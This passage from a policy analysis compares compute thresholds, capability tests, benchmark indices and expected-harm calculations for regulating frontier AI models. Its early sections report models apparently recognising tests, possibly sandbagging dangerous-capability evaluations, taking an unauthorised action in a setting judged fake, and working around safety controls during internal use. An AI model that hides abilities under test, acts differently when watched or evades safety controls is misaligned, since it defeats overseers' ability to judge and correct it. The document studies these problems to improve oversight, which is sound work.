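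Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, write that awareness of tests has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which examine whether an AI model behaves as its developer intends. In dangerous-capability evaluations, the concern is that a model might deliberately do badly. Anthropic used an AI grader to look for signs of this in 800 transcripts of biology and cybersecurity tests of Mythos 5.1 and generally found none. Finding no signs in a sample of that size would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4%, and would be reassuring only if the grader can recognise deliberate failure. The evidence of distortion is therefore much stronger for tests of behaviour than for tests of capability, on which most proposed thresholds rely.

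### Countermeasures and their limits

Hidden test sets prevent a developer from training on the questions. Anthropic's biology evaluation, for example, used unpublished RNA sequences from Dyno. However, the questions become less secret with use, because anyone who tests a closed AI model through its developer's interface sends them to the developer. A model may also recognise that a new question is part of a test.

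Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Mythos 5.1 itself. Independent testers can stop a developer from choosing which results to publish, if their contract lets them publish everything. But hiring an outside tester is not enough to prevent misleading results. The Building Research Establishment, an outside laboratory, ran Celotex's misleading fire test with Celotex as its customer. A regulator could instead choose the tester and charge the developer for the work.

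Outside testers also lack some of the best evidence. OpenAI notes that these testers generally cannot see records of real use, because users' conversations are private.

Further training can bring out abilities that prompting misses. In August 2025 OpenAI trained its gpt-oss model on biology and cybersecurity tasks to estimate what an attacker could do with the downloadable weights. In 2024 Greenblatt and colleagues deliberately taught AI models to underperform, then found that training on a few good examples often restored the hidden ability. Testers need permission to retrain the model. They also need correct examples or a reliable way to grade answers, and may have neither for a task that no expert can do.

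Inspecting a model's internal activity can reveal things that the model does not write down, and Anthropic did this with a tool that translates the activity into words. In one simulated conversation, Mythos 5.1 gave sensible support to a distressed user, while the tool's output indicated that the model was treating the exchange as a graded exercise. In other cases, a model apparently took the setting to be fake and performed an unauthorised action. Anthropic did not regard any of the findings as a sign of significant misalignment. The findings do not show how common such behaviour is, because Anthropic examined mostly transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged, from an early version of the model.

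Researchers can also suppress a model's internal signals that it is being tested. When Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved more in some scenarios, according to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. The original test had therefore made the model look safer than it was. But *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* points out that validating any measure of whether a model recognizes a test requires data from real use, which evaluators do not have before release.

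Developers can make tests more realistic by reusing conversations that real people had with an earlier model. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes an OpenAI method that removes identifying details from such conversations and has the new model continue them. Because the conversations reflect how people used the earlier model, the tests may miss dangers that arise only when a more capable model attracts new uses.

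Monitoring after release is the closest equivalent to the road test for cars, and it can find faults too rare to show up in a test. While staff used Mythos 5.1 internally, Anthropic found the model working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. A fault that occurred once in 10,000 sessions would have about a two-thirds chance of not appearing in an audit of 4,100 sessions, the size of Anthropic's.

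Monitoring a model after release cannot replace testing it beforehand, because monitoring may detect a dangerous ability only after somebody has used it. Volkswagen sold cars rigged to pass emissions tests for about six years before regulators acted. Developers also cannot monitor people who run downloaded weights on their own computers.

### How calculated thresholds compare

Answering test questions badly does not change how much compute was used to train an AI model, so evidence that AI models recognise tests is no reason to doubt a compute figure.

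The developer can still misreport its training compute, just as German banks appear to have understated the risk of their loans. A regulator that relies on compute therefore needs to guard against deception by the firm, while one that relies on tests also has to consider whether the model is behaving normally. Even a correct compute figure cannot show whether a model that failed a test lacked the ability or was hiding it, because its training compute would be the same in both cases.

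## How can prediction and testing be combined in one rule?

Most proposals combine prediction and testing in sequence. A compute threshold selects which AI models to examine, and test results then determine what their developers must do. Some critics think compute is too poor a guide to risk even for a first selection. Others would start from tested capability, compare AI models with the current frontier, or regulate companies instead of AI models. Every combination involves a tradeoff, because a rule that requires both kinds of evidence misses a larger number of dangerous models than a rule that accepts either kind, but burdens fewer harmless ones.

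### The dispute over compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler want compute to determine who has to notify the authorities and run evaluations, and they want the evaluation results to determine which safeguards are necessary. They argue that the first filter must be something regulators can measure easily and early, which rules out capability evaluations even though these are a better guide to risk. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* takes the same position and adds that the law needs a way to update the threshold.

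Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues on practical grounds for using compute thresholds to decide which models to test. Without such a filter, developers would have to run expensive dangerous-capability evaluations on every new AI model, including thousands that nobody expects to be dangerous, and only the largest companies could afford it. Some other filters, such as the number of users, can be measured only after release.

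Sara Hooker, who then led the research group Cohere For AI, argued in 2024 that the link between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for hard-coded thresholds, which she called "shortsighted and likely to fail" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper that draws on Hooker's essay, contrasts compute thresholds with the birth-weight thresholds that doctors use, which rest on good evidence linking birth weight directly to harm. In AI, capability also depends on data quality and training methods, and risk also depends on a model's safeguards and uses. The paper gives the example of Llama 3 8B, which outperforms Falcon 180B with less than a twentieth of the weights.

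That comparison overstates the problem for a compute threshold, because Meta trained the smaller model on far more text. Llama 3 8B used about 15 trillion tokens and 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, while Falcon 180B used 3.5 trillion tokens and about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Falcon therefore has about 22 times as many parameters but took only about five times as much compute. The example still supports Hooker, because the better model used less compute.

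Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's essay overlooks how a threshold can work as a filter and misdescribes the laws that use one. Their reply answers only half of the objection. Tests can release a large AI model from further duties if it turns out to be harmless, but no later stage catches a dangerous small model, because nobody has to test it.

Small models also matter increasingly for regulation, because extra compute at the time of use can make up for less training. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that adding this compute to the legal total would be awkward, since a model's status would then depend on how each customer used it. The effect is limited, because a model at GPT-4's level might not make good use of 100,000 times its usual compute. Transformer suggests also covering models whose capabilities match those of models above the threshold, as versions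 of California's vetoed bill SB 1047 did, but calls this "a bit of a fudge". Someone would have to test the smaller models to find out which match.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, prefers capability thresholds. Its *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes them as a compromise between risk thresholds and compute thresholds. A risk threshold, such as the probability of a given number of deaths, would be closest to what society cares about, but nobody can estimate such risks reliably for AI. Compute is easy to measure but only loosely related to harm, so the Forum considers it an initial filter at best.

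The Forum's position is closer to Heim and Koessler's than it first appears. The Forum is writing about companies' own safety policies, and a company that releases a few AI models a year can test them all. A regulator responsible for hundreds of models has a greater need for a filter to choose which ones to test. The Forum also leaves open how to decide when a model has crossed a capability threshold, which is the hardest part of relying on tests.

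### What a filter gains and loses

A made-up example shows how the choice of rule affects how many dangerous models are missed and how many harmless ones are flagged. Suppose developers release 200 AI models in a year and 10 are dangerous. A compute filter flags 30 models, including 9 of the dangerous ones. At every model size, tests catch 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 10% of harmless ones.

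If regulators test only the 30 models above the filter, on average they catch 0.8 × 9, or 7.2, of the dangerous ones and wrongly flag 0.1 × 21, or 2.1, of the harmless ones. If the law instead imposes duties on any model that the filter or the tests flag, it covers an average of 9 + 0.8 × 1, or 9.8, dangerous models and 21 + 0.1 × 169, or 37.9, harmless ones.

| Rule | Dangerous models caught | Dangerous models missed | False alarms | Models tested |
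|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute filter alone | 9 | 1 | 21 | 0 |
| Tests for all | 8 | 2 | 19 | 200 |
| Filter, then tests (both must flag the model) | 7.2 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 30 |
| Filter or tests (either is enough) | 9.8 | 0.2 | 37.9 | 170 |

Requiring both kinds of evidence removes nine-tenths of the false alarms that the compute filter produces on its own, but misses nearly three times as many dangerous models. Accepting either kind misses almost no dangerous models but flags a fifth of the harmless ones.

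Testing every model does not look worthwhile with these numbers. It catches only 0.8 more dangerous models than filtering first and then testing, and it produces 16.9 more false alarms. If each evaluation took one team a month, testing all 200 models would take that team almost 17 years, compared with two and a half years for 30.

Whether to add tests after the filter depends on how bad each error is. Adding them spares 18.9 harmless models but misses an additional 1.8 dangerous ones, so it is worthwhile only if missing a dangerous model is less than 10.5 times as bad as burdening a harmless one. That might be true if the burden is a ban on release, but it is very unlikely if the burden is filing a report.

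A law can avoid some of this tradeoff by attaching different duties to each stage, as Heim and Koessler propose. Developers of all 30 flagged models would have to notify the regulator and run tests, but only the 9.3 models that the tests also flagged would need costly safeguards.

The rule would still miss the dangerous model below the filter. Randomly testing 17 of the 170 unflagged models would have only an 8% chance of catching it. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating AI models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. This is meant to catch false declarations, but it would also pick out such models when their compute was declared honestly. A regulator could use cheap public benchmarks for this and save the expensive tests for the models that stand out.

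The figures in the table are based on the assumption that compute and tests make unrelated errors, which is probably too optimistic. Larger AI models tend to have more knowledge, so a test that mostly measures knowledge will raise many of its false alarms on models the filter has already flagged. If the tests wrongly flagged 40% of the harmless models that the filter flags, using the filter and then the tests would produce 8.4 false alarms instead of 2.1. At worst, all 19 of the tests' false alarms would be among the filter's 21, and testing would clear only two of the harmless models the filter had flagged.

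When the filter and the tests miss the same dangerous models, the harm is greatest under a rule that lets either kind of evidence trigger duties. Suppose the one dangerous model that the filter misses is also one of the two that the tests miss. The rule then catches 9 dangerous models, the same number as the filter alone. This could happen if a new training method produced a skill with little compute and the standard prompts failed to bring it out. A second source of evidence helps most when it fails for different reasons from the first, so better elicitation of small models may help more than a second measure of their size.

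### Moving the compute threshold

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes using compute to decide whether training may go ahead and using tests only to adjust the threshold. Its proposed international "pause button" would stop training runs above a certain size. It argues that dangerous-capability evaluations cannot be the main trigger because they do not cover unknown ways for an AI model to fail. A compute limit does cover unforeseen dangers, as long as they appear only in large training runs.

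Tests of broad ability would show when to lower the limit. Suppose a certain score used to require 10²⁵ FLOP and a new model reaches it with 4 × 10²⁴. Regulators could lower the limit to 4 × 10²⁴, or further, since Al Ramiah and colleagues recommend a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

The argument about unforeseen dangers is a good one, and no testing programme fully answers it. But the compute limit would also stop every harmless training run of the same size, and regulators would always lower it late, because they would learn that less compute was enough to produce a dangerous model only after somebody had trained one. They would also need a reason to test that model, since the rule would not cover models below the limit.

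Regulators have reason to lower a compute threshold as algorithms become more efficient, but also to raise it as training runs grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that by the end of 2028, 165 AI models will have been trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, 81 of them with more than 10²⁶. Erben and colleagues, who want regulators to concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models, advised the EU in 2025 to raise its threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and review it twice a year. They also suggested tying it to the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of that run's compute. If the largest run used 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10²⁶. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) raises a similar option for Britain.

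A relative threshold of this kind would keep a regulator's workload manageable. But developers could not calculate it if their rivals kept training compute secret, and Costa found no public compute figures for closed AI systems released in 2026. Raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶ also looks like worse advice now than in 2025, because it would have removed the presumption of systemic risk from most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Focusing on the most advanced models may still be sensible, but regulators need a better measure than compute to rank them.

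A rule can also define frontier AI by test scores. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts general-purpose AI as frontier AI if its performance on a broad set of benchmarks is no more than a year behind the best. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR reports, a model a year behind the leader can do tasks only about a tenth as long, so the definition covers models of very different ability. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a definition based on capabilities relevant to the risks that the laws address. Such a definition would suit a law about danger better than a ranking by general ability would, but it would require harder tests.

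### A benchmark index for the EU

*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, is the most detailed proposal for ranking AI models by test scores. It combines several benchmark scores into one number and compares that number with a reference model's. This suits the EU's legal test, which is also defined relative to the most advanced models.

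They collected the scores of 33 AI models on four benchmarks and put the benchmarks on a common scale. The weights come from principal component analysis, the technique that Ruan and colleagues used for their scaling laws. The first component, a weighted combination that Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret as general capability, explained 69% of the variation between models. The resulting equation is

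Index = 3.27G + 2.60K + 2.30M + 1.98H − 5.25

G is the result on GPQA Diamond (science), K on MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge), M on MATH Level 5 (competition maths) and H on HumanEval (programming), each as a fraction between 0 and 1. Hobbhahn and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o as an illustrative reference model. Its score of 0.99 becomes the threshold, and nine of the 33 models, including GPT-4o, reach it.

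The table lists some of their results alongside training compute, estimated with the formula 6 × P × D. The estimate for DeepSeek-V3 is based on only the 37 billion weights that the model uses for each token.

| AI model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond | MATH Level 5 | HumanEval | Index | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 79% | 66% | 95% | 97% | 3.11 | Not disclosed |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76% | 55% | 66% | 88% | 1.83 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
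| GPT-4o | 74% | 44% | 48% | 90% | 0.99 | Not disclosed |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 73% | 36% | 45% | 83% | 0.52 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The index and the EU's compute threshold give conflicting results for two of these models. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with nearly four times the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP but scores below GPT-4o on the index. DeepSeek-V3 was trained with a third of the threshold and scores well above GPT-4o. A regulator who relied on compute alone would have examined Llama 3.1 405B but not DeepSeek-V3, the higher-scoring model.

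To save money, Hobbhahn and colleagues would exclude weak models early. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro, which most developers run anyway, would need no further testing. The next step is GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5, with suggested minimums of 40% and 45%. Only models that pass would go on to the other benchmarks, including the most expensive ones, tests of AI agents. Among the 33 models, the first step would exclude 19, and the second would exclude another three if models had to meet both minimums. The 11 left would include all nine models that score at least as high as GPT-4o.

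Early exclusion can also magnify a testing mistake. DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest reasoning models of early 2025, scored only 50% on MMLU-Pro in this exercise because it often ran out of tokens before answering, so it would have been excluded at the first step. Hobbhahn and colleagues describe their data as a proof of concept with known faults. This fault is easy to spot because the model is well known, but a similar one would be harder to spot in an unfamiliar model, especially if the developer had run the test and wanted a low score.

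The proposal includes some protection against understated scores. The regulator would specify how to run each benchmark, and if it got a much better score than the developer using the same method, its result would replace the developer's. Hobbhahn and colleagues also expect companies to avoid low scores because customers look at benchmark results. This deterrent is probably weaker than it sounds, since a company could report a poor result to the regulator and advertise a different benchmark.

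Small differences in score also matter near the threshold. Mistral Large scored 0.94, just below GPT-4o. Answering about three more of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions correctly, a gain of 1.6 percentage points, would have raised it to GPT-4o's level. The overall ranking is more stable, since removing any one of the four benchmarks changed it only slightly.

Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the benchmarks, the reference model and the testing instructions every six months. They would replace a benchmark once the top three AI models scored within one percentage point of the maximum, which regulators could adjust for faulty questions. In 2025 they thought HumanEval was plausibly saturated and MMLU-Pro might be close. MATH Level 5 and GPQA Diamond still distinguished between leading models that February, but o3-mini had scored 95% on MATH Level 5, and in November Google reported that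 Gemini 3 Pro scored about 92% on GPQA Diamond. Some GPQA questions may have no correct answer, so the practical maximum is probably below 100%.

All four benchmarks have therefore lost most of their power to rank the best AI models. Perfect scores on all four would give an index of only 4.90, and o3-mini had already reached 3.11 in early 2025. The method can continue with harder benchmarks, but it would need a new equation.

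A rule could combine the index with a compute threshold linked to the largest training run. Developers would notify the regulator before training if their planned compute exceeded the threshold, and the index would show afterwards whether the model was among the most advanced. The EU's rebuttal procedure already lets developers submit benchmark results, and a standard index would make them easier to compare. But the index would not show whether a model could help make a weapon. Hobbhahn and colleagues themselves warn against using programming benchmarks to judge abilities in biology.

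### Regulating companies instead of AI models

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. This has clear advantages when developers constantly update their models and distil small ones from large ones. A company gains nothing by splitting one training run into several models if the law covers the whole company. Many of the relevant precautions, such as protecting weights from theft and letting employees report dangers, also apply to the company rather than to any one model.

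*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) objects that thresholds based on a company's size may cover huge firms in other industries that are only exploring AI. A threshold based on spending on AI development would avoid most of this problem, although firms could dispute which spending counts. It would still miss a small company that trains a dangerous AI model cheaply. Company size is also a proxy, and a weaker one than training compute for what a particular model can do.

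Company-based rules can determine which developers must have a safety policy and let inspectors in, but they don't identify which models to test. Regulators can use compute or benchmark scores to choose which models need a full evaluation. California's SB 53 partly follows this approach by reserving its fuller duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A well-funded company with little revenue so far could escape those duties, so spending on AI might be a better measure.

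The California report advises against using compute alone for any of these purposes. It describes thresholds based on risk evaluations and on a model's observed effects as promising but hard to apply. For example, the developer of an open model may not know who is using it.

### Thresholds derived from expected harm

Ideally, a regulator would decide how much harm is tolerable and work backwards to the capability that would cause it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, published in July 2026, tries to do this for cyberattacks and biological weapons. For each kind of attack, its formula is

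expected annual harm = N × P × h

N is the number of attempts a year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm from a successful attempt. The harm attributed to AI is the extra harm from giving people access to a particular model.

For example, the calculation assumes that criminals attempt 50,000 ransomware attacks on large companies a year. Half succeed, at an average cost of $4 million each, so the annual harm is $100 billion. It also assumes that public access to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, adds 5,000 attempts a year, of which 60% succeed. The extra harm is 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion a year.

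Across ten kinds of attack, the total comes to $67.9 billion a year. The researchers compare this with the $1 billion in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. To stay below that figure, a developer would have to reduce attackers' effective access to about 1.5% (1/67.9) of what an ordinary public service gives them. The comparison is loose, because SB 53 refers to a single incident and the calculation adds up a year of mostly small ones.

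Some of the inputs come from evidence, but most of them are the researchers' own guesses, as they acknowledge.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide harm from cybercrime | $500 billion a year | Outside estimate, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion |
| Mythos Preview's success in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network | 6 of 10 attempts | Measured |
| Success rate against real companies | 60% | Assumed equal to the simulation |
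| Division of the harm among ten kinds of attack | $12 billion to $100 billion each | Guessed, to add up to $500 billion |
| Extra attempts because of AI | 2% to 20% | Guessed |
| Exposure under different forms of release | From almost none for internal use to twice the public level for open weights | Guessed |

The measured capability has little effect on the estimated harm. If a model never completed the simulated attack, the estimate would still be $49.9 billion, because most of the harm comes from simpler crimes such as phishing. The total would exceed $1 billion whether or not the model could break into a company by itself, so the calculation cannot show how capable a model must be to need stronger safeguards. It also leaves out any benefit of AI to defenders, who may be best equipped against those simpler crimes.

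The researchers therefore base their proposed cyber threshold on test results rather than the dollar figures. They would require stronger safeguards once an AI model completes the whole simulated attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, with 100 million tokens for each attempt. No model had done so before 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. A shared threshold would have covered both models, whereas under the companies' own policies GPT-5.5 triggered extra safeguards and Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold for Mythos Preview to cross.

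The rule applies when the lower end of an exact confidence interval is above zero. This is stricter than it sounds, because under the method the researchers chose, a single success is enough. The chance of crossing the threshold therefore depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model with a true success rate of 5% would have a 40% chance of crossing it in 10 attempts and a 99% chance in 100. The researchers require evaluators to fix the number of attempts in advance, and a legislator would have to choose that number as carefully as the threshold itself.

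For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to propose a threshold. There have been too few sophisticated attacks for estimates of N, P or h to be backtested against past attacks, as banks backtest their estimates of trading losses. Existing tests mostly cover planning and laboratory knowledge, and no standard test covers the physical work of preparing and releasing a weapon.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) describe a wider version of the same difficulty in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. Risk calculations for nuclear plants and aircraft assume that engineers can list the ways a system might fail, which is not possible for a general-purpose AI model in an open environment. The EU's Code of Practice calls for state-of-the-art risk modelling by developers but does not define it, and Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on a definition. Expected-harm calculations can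 still expose hidden assumptions and missing measurements, but they do not yet meet engineering regulators' conditions for accepting a calculation, because nobody has shown that they predict real harm.

For AI models that speed up AI research, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* replaces expected harm with the rate of AI progress. A model would cross the threshold if it sped up AI progress to at least five times the earlier trend for at least three months. The paper measures progress with a composite of benchmark scores, on which Anthropic's models gained about 16 points a year between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and about 44 between Claude Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview. That is 2.7 times the earlier rate, so Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold.

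These inputs are measurements, but they depend partly on the choice of benchmarks, and the scores do not show whether AI caused the acceleration. The method also measures acceleration from before the developer had Mythos Preview, so any speed-up from using that model would appear only in its successors' scores.
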